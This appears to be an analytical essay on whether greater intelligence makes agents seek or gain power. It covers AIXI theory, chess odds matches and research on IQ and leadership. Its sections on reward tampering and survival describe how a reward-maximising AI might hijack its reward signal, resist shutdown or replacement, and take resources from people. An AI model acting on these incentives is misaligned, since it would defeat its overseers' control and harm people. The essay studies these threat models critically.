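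What an agent can expect without seeking power matters just as much. If it can already expect an outcome worth 0.95, a 90% chance of absolute power isn't good enough to justify trying. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

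An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way, because one of them can then be sure of getting its choice only if the others can't prevent it.

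## Would an agent with the highest possible universal intelligence seek power?

None of the power-seeking theorems uses an intelligence score, but if universal intelligence predicts power-seeking, the agent with the highest possible score should clearly seek power. That agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove things about how it would behave.

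AIXI gives every computable environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), as in the formula for Υ. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that made the observation most likely. It then calculates every possible plan's expected future reward across the weighted environments and takes the first action of the best plan.

Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The first shows a green light and gives a reward of 1 for going left. The second shows a red light and gives a reward of 1 for going right. An agent that always goes left scores 0.125, and one that always goes right scores 0.031. AIXI goes left on green and right on red, so it scores 0.156, the highest possible score.

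AIXI has the highest Υ almost by definition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that an agent's Υ is its expected reward in the weighted mixture of environments, and AIXI is the policy that maximizes this. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that already had AIXI at the top.

An agent that discounts future rewards can get close to the top score with almost no computation per move. It can use a table to look up what AIXI would do in the early steps and then act arbitrarily. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 44 make up less than 1% of the total, so an agent with a table for the first 44 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI. If each observation is a single bit, that table has about 18 trillion entries, and nobody knows how to fill it in.

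### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI searches through all its plans again at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with learning. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another, ζ, about its own policy. To value an action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as ζ predicts. It then takes the highest-valued action and updates ζ, so it expects slightly better behaviour from itself next time. In tests of computable approximations, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

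Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time, assuming Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". This roughly means that it must not fall much further short of AIXI after an action it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that it meets this condition. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) consider the assumption unjustified and avoid it by making their agent occasionally act at random. The agent's performance then comes within a small margin of the best possible, depending on how often it acts at random.

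Self-AIXI must also include its own policy among those it considers it might be following, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as crucial. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the agent's predictions about itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs of this kind using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can query about their own behaviour.

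### The argument from empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent like this seeks power directly as well as for the sake of reward. They start with the divergence between the best policy, π\*, and the agent's prediction of its own policy:

D(π\* ‖ ζ) = Σ π\*(a) log₂(π\*(a)/ζ(a))

The sum runs over actions, and D is zero when the two policies agree. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term based on this divergence to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions.

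They then turn to empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about its later states. This is hard to calculate because one has to know how likely each action was, given where the agent ended up. A common shortcut is to guess these probabilities. Any error in the guess lowers the result:

estimated information = I(A; S) − divergence between the true probabilities and the guess

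The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the real amount, and researchers call its highest value "variational empowerment". Hayashi and Takahashi use π\* for the true probabilities and ζ for the guess, which makes the divergence in this bound the same as the one in Self-AIXI. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\*, so the divergence goes to zero and the estimate reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

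The last step doesn't follow. When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the information that the agent's actions actually carry. Empowerment is the most information they *could* carry if the agent chose its actions for that purpose. Hayashi and Takahashi maximise over guesses, whereas maximising empowerment means choosing actions that lead to states with many options.

For example, the courier robot's empowerment over one step at the depot is 1.58 bits. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, the best policy always takes the road. Observing a certain action gives no information, so I(A; S) is zero. If ζ at first gives the road a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit and the estimate is −1. As ζ improves, the estimate rises to a maximum of 0, which is still well below the robot's empowerment.

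If only the off state gave reward, ζ would come to predict that the robot switches itself off. The divergence would then be zero and the estimate would again be at its maximum, but the robot would have reduced its empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi also use a version of the agent that picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With the original rewards, this robot takes the road about 67% of the time and nearly always stays put otherwise, so its action carries 0.91 bits of information. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which action is best, but it cuts the information to about 0.01 bits. The amount of information therefore depends on the units of reward, and the robot doesn't choose its actions to increase it.

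The earlier steps have problems too. Hayashi and Takahashi describe the divergence term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but Catt and colleagues' definition doesn't include it. The agent would also need to know the best policy, π\*, to calculate the term, and an agent that knew π\* could just follow it. The term also has the wrong sign. It subtracts a positive multiple of log(π\*/ζ) from each action's value, which penalises exactly the actions that π\* takes more often than ζ predicts.

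Hayashi and Takahashi's remaining point is that maximising reward "often requires" reaching states that give the agent more control. That may be true, but it is the usual argument for instrumental convergence, which depends on the agent's goals and environment. Having the highest possible Υ doesn't give AIXI any additional incentive to seek control.

### A universal agent that does nothing

AIXI's behaviour also depends on the reference machine used to measure K. The choice matters little for prediction, because enough data will correct a poor starting weight. It matters much more for action, because an agent gets no data about the results of actions it never takes.

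Leike and Hutter use this to make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They construct a machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever. An agent that does nothing never sees evidence against this environment, so the environment's weight never falls.

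Suppose the machine makes AIXI 99% sure that the threat is real. If AIXI disobeys, it can expect a reward of at most about 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because it believes it has only a 1% chance of escaping punishment. If it expects 0.3 from sitting still, it will sit still, even if it could actually get 0.9 by taking over the building.

This passive agent has the highest possible Υ on its own machine but could score close to the minimum on a different one. Leike and Hutter also prove that every computable policy scores almost as high as AIXI on some machine. A policy of grabbing every available resource could therefore score near the top, just as a policy of doing nothing could. Unless we specify the machine, we cannot tell from a high Υ whether an agent is passive or ambitious.

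It is hard to state a rule that excludes these machines for being contrived, though Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural. In the example above, the bad machine can run any program written for the ordinary one if we add a prefix of only 7 bits. We could require the translation to be short in both directions, but we would still have to choose a machine to compare the others against. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

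Michael Timothy Bennett objects to the whole approach in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). What a piece of software does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat the software as a mind with its own intelligence. He compares this mistake to Descartes' separation of mind and body, and proposes describing an agent as part of its environment instead. This criticism is especially relevant to power, since an agent's body and position largely determine what its actions can do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines related problems that arise because AIXI's design places it outside the world it acts on.

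Even with an ordinary reference machine, AIXI may miss opportunities because it stops exploring. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, is guaranteed to eventually come close to the best possible performance in every computable environment. Cohen, Carpenter Catt and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, agents that explore enough to have such a guarantee end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1, because they keep testing everything and eventually test something fatal.

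### When death is worth zero

Survival is one of the main goals that instrumental convergence predicts agents will have. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that whether a universal agent wants to survive can depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

The probabilities that an environment in AIXI's mixture assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward treats death exactly like entering a permanent state with zero reward.

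Rewards for AIXI usually lie between 0 and 1, so death is the worst possible outcome. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can earn 0.6 per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Staying alive is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, it earns −0.4 per step and staying alive is worth −4. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now seeks it. The agent is just as capable as before and still ranks all the lives it could lead in the same order.

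Designers could avoid this by explicitly setting a reward for death and shifting it along with the other rewards. Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a safety measure instead. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, though they admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, can also become overconfident about surviving. Suppose it initially thinks two environments are equally likely, one safe and the other with a 10% chance of death at every step. After it survives 20 steps, it considers the safe one about eight times as likely, because only 12% of agents in the dangerous one would have lasted that long. AIXI can never observe its own death, so it never gets evidence that would correct this belief. As it survives more risks, it lowers its estimate of the danger and has less reason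 to protect itself.

This applies only to risks that AIXI takes. If it always avoids a cliff, it can keep believing that jumping would kill it.

### Taking control of the reward

An agent that maximises a reward signal might try to control the signal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. An agent that gets its reward through its observations can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

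Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, for example, the agent will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use the box too, because it could feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. It would then predict perfectly while knowing nothing about the world outside. Only an agent that wants to learn about its environment would not use the box all the time, since false observations wouldn't teach it anything. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments aren't complete proofs, and proposes that agents should instead value what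 their learned model implies about the world.

An agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward without taking anything from anyone. But Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. If somebody could replace the agent with a program that doesn't use the box, the agent would have a reason to prevent this. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent would behave exactly like one whose only goal was to survive.

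How much power such an agent would want depends on how safe it already is and how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per step until somebody shuts it down. With γ = 0.99, reducing the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the value of its future from about 50 to 91. With γ = 0.9, the same reduction raises it only from 9.2 to 9.9. A patient agent would therefore give up much more to make itself secure.

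Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made a broader argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience doesn't show whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by holding a paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, it has reason to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne think it would keep using resources to make its reward more secure, which could bring it into conflict with people who need the same resources.

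The argument depends on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, and it must plan rationally when uncertain. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and it must lose little by testing that hypothesis against the alternative. Some available plan must let it interfere with the reward. A sufficiently advanced agent must also be likely to beat weaker opponents if winning is possible.

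The assumption about bias is the kind that Leike and Hutter's result calls into question. An agent that was almost certain it would be punished for touching the camera might never run the test. The argument also applies less well to agents that imitate people or look only a short way ahead. When its assumptions hold, the argument gives a much better reason to expect power-seeking than Hayashi and Takahashi's does. That reason depends on the agent's desire and ability to protect its reward, and it doesn't require the highest possible Υ.

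### How little one world counts

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, we could infer very little from an agent's Υ about what it could do in any particular world. An environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). An agent's total reward in it is between 0 and 1, so going from complete failure to complete success there would raise Υ by at most 10^(−301).

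Suppose agent A would earn the maximum reward in that world and agent B would earn nothing. If B earns 0.001 more than A in a single 10-bit environment, and they do equally well everywhere else, B has the higher Υ. Its advantage in the simple environment adds about one millionth to its Υ, which is about 10^295 times more than A gains from the complex world.

A complexity of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, about the length of a short text message, and a description of a real society with its laws, institutions and people would surely be far longer. A short program might describe the laws of physics and leave the rest to chance, but Υ would then average the agent's reward over all the histories those laws allow, and our society would again make up only a tiny part of that average.

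The obvious reply is that an agent rarely succeeds in only one environment. The abilities that help it in a complex world, such as learning from mistakes and planning ahead, should also help in many simpler ones, which affect Υ much more. A huge number of environments also have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Their combined weight is roughly 2^(−K(1000)), up to a factor that depends on the reference machine. Because a very short program can print 1,000, this is vastly more than the weight of a single such environment, which is about 2^(−1000). A skill that helps in most of these environments could therefore make a noticeable difference to Υ.

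This reply works well for general skills, but it leaves out knowledge that is useful in only one society. Suppose two agents are identical except that one knows a particular country's language, which of its ministers distrust each other and how its central bank approves payments. This knowledge is worthless in most other environments, so it barely affects Υ, but it could decide which agent gains influence in that country.

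A good general learner could acquire this knowledge in time, but it might make many mistakes first. Leike and Hutter note that in the simple task of predicting a computable sequence of bits, an ideal predictor makes at most a number of errors proportional to the sequence's complexity. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the predictor could make roughly a thousand mistakes, and most bids for power would fail after far fewer.

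## How far can skill make up for a lack of resources?

Chess lets us vary skill and resources separately, because a player can agree to start with a piece missing, which is called giving odds. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, to give odds to people on the website Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the handicap at about 3 for a knight, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, on a scale where 1 is the loss of a particular pawn. A master who started without a knight would normally lose to an equally strong master.

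### A knight, a rook or a queen down

In the table, "3+2" means that the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. A win counts for 1 point and a draw for half a point.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time control | Leela's points – opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | 3+2 and longer | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 3+2 | 8–2 |
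| Knight | Awonder Liang, same match | Longer | 1.5–2.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 club players and masters, November 2025 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3+1 | 14–20 |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess on Lichess | 1+0 | 363–83 |

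Navara and Liang have almost identical ratings, so the difference between their results is mostly due to changes in Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that Navara faced an ordinary network with adjusted settings, while Liang faced one trained for odds games. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) says that in the training games, Leela played a knight down against an engine that imitates strong human play.

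Strength at ordinary chess would have predicted these results poorly. Komodo, an earlier engine, was already far better than any human in normal games, but at knight odds it won only 3 games against grandmasters, drew 8 and lost 10. The retrained Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported several of the other scores in forum threads, including *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He has an interest in Leela doing well, but anyone can look up the games on Lichess. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive queen-for-knight games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one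 of the world's best blitz players, won the prize.

### What thinking time is worth

Leela usually moves within a second or two at any time control, so only the human uses the extra time at longer controls. In Liang's match, Leela won six games and lost none at 3+2, but won none and lost one at longer controls.

The rook-odds results give a rough price for this time. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

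1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leela's rook-odds results correspond to a rating of 2909 against top-50 grandmasters at 3+2, and 2321 in Jerusalem at 90+30. Over a 60-move game, 3+2 gives a player 5 seconds per move and 90+30 gives 120, so 24 times as much thinking time was worth about 600 points. That is roughly 130 points per doubling, enough to turn an even match into a 68% score. The true figure may be lower, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest.

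Even one extra second per move can matter. Beating Leela at queen-for-knight odds took more than 70 moves on average, so a player with three minutes and no extra time would have less than 2.6 seconds per move. One added second increases that by about 40%. A participant in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* objected that such fast games prove little because people make silly mistakes in them. That is a fair criticism of the games as a measure of the players' skill. But people also have to make hurried decisions in a crisis, and the results suggest that a better-resourced side should avoid being rushed by a more skilful one.

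Turning an advantage in resources into a win also takes skill. An extra rook did not guarantee a win, even with 90 minutes. Lichess scores the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with an engine's choices, and nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy. Some players lost with 90–92%.

### When more search makes Leela weaker

We might expect Leela to do even better if it searched further ahead. But with its standard search, it played worse beyond a certain point. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often it beat a fixed opponent at queen odds while examining different numbers of positions (nodes) per move:

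| Nodes per move | Standard search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In a standard search, the opponent's simulated replies get better as the search goes deeper. Kaufman explains that in a lost position, a deep search rates every move as hopeless, so the engine picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. With a shallower search, it is more likely to try a trap that a person might miss. Joshi's method stops refining the opponent's replies after a small number of nodes but keeps searching for Leela's best moves, so the simulated opponent can still make mistakes and extra search helps.

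With 100 nodes, the new search did slightly better than the old one did with 800, so here the more efficient method also gave greater raw capability. Wins per node, like other efficiency ratios, would still be higher with the smaller budget: about 90 times higher for the new search at 100 nodes than at 20,000.

Much of Leela's skill at odds is in making the game difficult for a fallible opponent. It avoids even exchanges because having 8 pieces against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that at odds, creating tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. An agent with few resources might gain more from a good model of its rivals' mistakes than from planning further ahead.

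### Exchanging training for search

Hex is a simpler game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021) used it in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* to measure how playing strength depends on compute. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had them play each other.

In the middle of the range, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

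More compute improves play only within a certain range. A network needs a minimum amount of training to play better than chance, and this minimum quadruples with each step up in board size. The compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold per step. Once both players are perfect, more compute helps neither of them. A slightly better agent therefore has little to gain in a contest that is easy enough for everyone to play well, while in a hard one, an agent with little compute may never do better than chance.

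Jones also found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search, so a network that had needed to examine 450 positions per move could play as well by examining 30. He suggests that the two multiples are this close because search has to improve only one move, whereas training has to improve play in every position. As with language models, the network that needs less compute to run may have needed more to train.

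*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later found similar patterns in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, but AlphaZero fell well below the curve predicted from those games. Either the law doesn't carry over to larger games like chess and Go, or AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger.

Researchers have since studied the same trade-off in language models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and letting it attempt each problem k times. The best use of that compute is to train a smaller model on much more text than usual, because each of its attempts takes less compute. The paper counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so in practice a judge has to pick out the right one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*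 (2025) finds, in a mathematical model, that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. A bid for power usually allows few attempts, and nobody may be able to tell beforehand which plan is best, so training probably matters more there.

### Does the advantage fade over longer horizons?

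The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that intelligence helps less in the real world as plans get longer, because the outcomes are harder to foresee. Similarly, a sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple one, but far enough ahead, neither does better than the seasonal average. They therefore expect AI systems to be much better engineers than people, but not much better chief executives.

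When forecast errors grow exponentially, even much more accurate measurements extend a forecast only a little. Suppose the errors double every day. A forecaster whose measurements are 1,000 times as accurate can then predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.

But an agent can often pursue a distant goal without predicting far ahead, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Leela does something like this when it plays at queen odds. It searched only 800 nodes per move when Kaufman described its settings, and it didn't need to foresee the winning move at the start, because a small advantage in judgment at each of 70 moves was enough. So the returns to skill in a long contest need not diminish as fast as the returns to long-range prediction.

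A better argument from Barak and Edelman is that people can get short-term skill from AI too. They doubt that an AI system with long-term goals would have an insurmountable advantage over people who use AI systems for short-term work. The odds matches can't test this, because the human isn't allowed to consult an engine. In ordinary chess, a person would hold their own against an engine by copying the moves of an equally good one. The argument works as long as people have tools about as good as their rival's, use them quickly enough, and can trust them.

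They also doubt that developers can train AI systems to pursue long-term goals. If every step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent gets through 20 steps 36% of the time but through 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it rarely earns a reward to learn from. An agent in the real world also can't return to an earlier position and try something else, as it can in a game, though simulations and rewards for intermediate steps can help. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more widely than they did in 2022, so the difficulty looks more like an obstacle than a fixed limit.

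### Can small advantages add up?

Ramez Naam made a different argument about diminishing returns, suggesting that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as its designers could then design one only about 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies that the system could at least copy itself, and that the calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power when the system might obtain more.

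He also argues that small advantages can have large effects. By the Elo formula, Komodo in 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches.

This works so well because 94% is already a large advantage. An agent that wins 55% of games would win only 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches. Many contests for influence have few rounds, and the rounds may not be independent. If a recession hurts the same party in every district, contesting more districts won't average out that bad luck.

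Compounding can also be slow. Suppose a skilled investor has a tenth of a rival's wealth, and the ratio of the investor's wealth to the rival's grows by 1% a year. Catching up would take about 231 years, or about 24 if the ratio grew by 10% a year. A large gap in resources can therefore protect the richer side for a long time unless the skilled side's advantage is also large.

A little help at the right moment can make a large difference. In Keren's (2026) *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, two equally weak chess engines played each other while a far stronger one advised White. White averaged about 0.51 points per game without advice, 0.71 with one well-timed move, and 0.82 with two. Five moves at random times raised the average only to 0.59. The adviser's advantage in skill was large, but the results show that an agent may need such an advantage only at a few decisive points, if it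 can recognise them.

Branwen's claim about resources is the hardest to assess. He asks how intelligent an AI system confined to one computer could be if it can't get out. But the gifted organiser in solitary confinement is still just as clever, even though she can't leave. Whether an agent can get more resources depends on who controls those resources and how well they are guarded, so we can't assume that it will get them when we ask how much power intelligence brings.

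### What a chessboard leaves out

Leela can capture its opponent's pieces or promote a pawn, but it can't bring in pieces from outside the game. A trader with a good record can borrow money, and a politician can raise it, so skill may make up for starting with less more easily in markets and politics than in chess. But richer competitors can also borrow or raise money, and lenders usually prefer borrowers who already have assets.

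Chess players also have no allies. In politics, smaller parties may unite against one that is gaining ground, or side with it, hoping to share its success. The rules of chess are also fixed, whereas a government losing to a clever rival might freeze the rival's accounts or ban it. An agent without authority has fewer ways to change the rules, but it might find an action that nobody thought to forbid.

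Finally, the side with more resources may not need to win. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw, since Leela would generally accept a repetition of moves while it was far behind. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, a forum member with a modest Lichess rating of 2082 posted three games he had drawn at rook odds. He locked the pawns together and then moved his king back and forth, in one game until move 125. A draw didn't help anyone trying to win Kaufman's prize, but it would suit a government or company that only wants to keep what it has.

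## How well does intelligence predict who holds power among people?

A president's power, unlike a win at chess, depends on millions of people accepting it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks that many people who worry about superintelligence overlook this. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin was the most intelligent person ever. But if intelligence is something narrower, such as skill with abstract ideas, then the most intelligent people are not the most powerful, because "the physicists are not running the world".

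Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and his office gives him much of its authority. Games like Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong idea about power because they reward strategic reasoning by design. Patel accepts that AI systems could seek power, but he doubts that training them to be good at tasks like coding makes them much more powerful.

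Legg and Hutter's formal score avoids the problem with Stalin, since an agent can't take a government with it from one environment to the next. Patel's claim about where power comes from is harder to answer. One reader of his blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power may all matter without making intelligence a weak input. The reader also pointed out that an AI system that can copy itself and share its memories is already a group, so it may need less cooperation from others. Another reader thought that ten more IQ points would have made Trump worse at gaining power, because he would have relied less on instinct.

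### Test scores and leadership

In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined results from 151 samples. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after they corrected for range restriction. The average correlation between intelligence test scores and ratings of leaders' performance was only 0.17. They concluded that the relationship between intelligence and leadership was "considerably lower than previously thought".

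Range restriction occurs when a sample leaves out part of the population. Few people with very low scores become managers, so a study of managers compares people who are fairly similar in intelligence. Other differences between them then account for more of the variation in success. If r is the correlation in the whole population, and the scores in the sample are only u times as spread out, the correlation in the sample will be

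ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.3 and u = 0.5, the correlation among managers is about 0.16, roughly half of r, even though intelligence helps each manager as much as it helps anyone else.

### What a correlation of 0.3 can predict

The economist Jay Zagorsky studied 7,403 Americans whom interviewers had followed since 1979. Macmillan's textbook figure *Smart and rich?* reports a correlation of 0.30 between their test scores and their later income. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, but Zagorsky found no strong relationship between intelligence and total wealth.

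Wealth is probably the better measure of power, because people can spend their savings on influence. But Zagorsky compared the wealth of people in similar circumstances. If those circumstances included education or income, the comparison would leave out some of the benefit of intelligence.

A correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and income leaves 91% of the variance in income unexplained. If intelligence and income ranks follow a joint bell curve, the more intelligent of two random people will have the higher income about 60% of the time. About 22% of people in the top tenth for intelligence will also be in the top tenth for income, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of this size would be useful for making predictions about thousands of people, but it's a poor way to identify one person who will become a millionaire.

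Because the correlation between intelligence and power is imperfect, the most powerful people needn't be the most intelligent. Someone who ranks first in a million for power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.3, that person's expected intelligence is 0.3 × 4.75 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 121. Roughly one person in 13 scores higher. Even with a correlation of 0.8, a country of 100 million people would have thousands who were more intelligent than its leader. Patel is right that heads of state don't have the highest scores, but this is only weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help people become head of state.

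### Who runs large companies?

For decades, the Swedish military tested almost every man at about 18. Researchers can compare these scores with the positions the men reached much later, knowing that power can't have improved the scores. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The data include cognitive ability, height and "noncognitive" ability. For the last, psychologists interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

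The table compares the median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) with other men. The last column gives each trait's weight in predicting who will run a company of any size.

| Trait | Men who score lower | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

For chief executives, at least, intelligence matters more than height, although Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height.

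Half of the large-company chief executives came from the top 17% in cognitive ability, so men in that group were nearly five times as likely as other men to get such a job. Men in the top 5% for the combined traits were 19 times as likely as other men. But their chance was still only about 0.1%, because there were over 60,000 of them and, judging by the paper's figures, only about 140 large-company chief executives. If those 140 held the most power of all 1.3 million men, a correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence and power, which is close to Judge and colleagues' estimate, would be enough to explain their median cognitive score.

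Adams and colleagues doubt that most of the 60,000 lacked interest in the job, because men with equally good traits in lower-level management outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. They suggest that experience, connections and luck also matter. Among chief executives, the three traits explained only 7% of the variation in company size and 9% in pay. These figures would be higher among men in general, because the traits vary less among chief executives (range restriction).

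Men who ran a family company they had founded or inherited scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of other companies. They already controlled a company, so they didn't need to persuade a board to hire them.

### Politicians and their brothers

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the same military tests to records of everyone who ran for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament from 1982 to 2010. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament about 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Doctors, academic economists and political scientists scored higher than both groups, but the academics had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which fits Patel's remark about physicists.

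The psychologists based the leadership score on interviews, but they had already seen each man's cognitive results, so their ratings may partly reflect intelligence. This could overstate the importance of personality and understate that of intelligence, for both chief executives and politicians.

Council candidates who didn't win a seat scored only slightly above the average man. Intelligence therefore seems to predict who gains office better than who seeks it. This is weak evidence about the desire for power, since Swedish parties put forward long lists of candidates, some of whom may not care much about winning.

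Family background could explain why politicians have higher scores. Wealthy parents might pay for schooling that raises their son's test score and also introduce him to party leaders who help him into office. His score would then predict his success even if his intelligence didn't contribute to it.

To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so most of the difference remains between men with the same parents. The other 30% needn't come from privilege, because brothers tend to have similar abilities anyway.

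Family money seems to matter more in business than in politics. Councillors' fathers had almost exactly the same spread of incomes as other men, while the fathers of large-company chief executives were much more likely to have had high incomes.

### Does intelligence stop mattering at the top?

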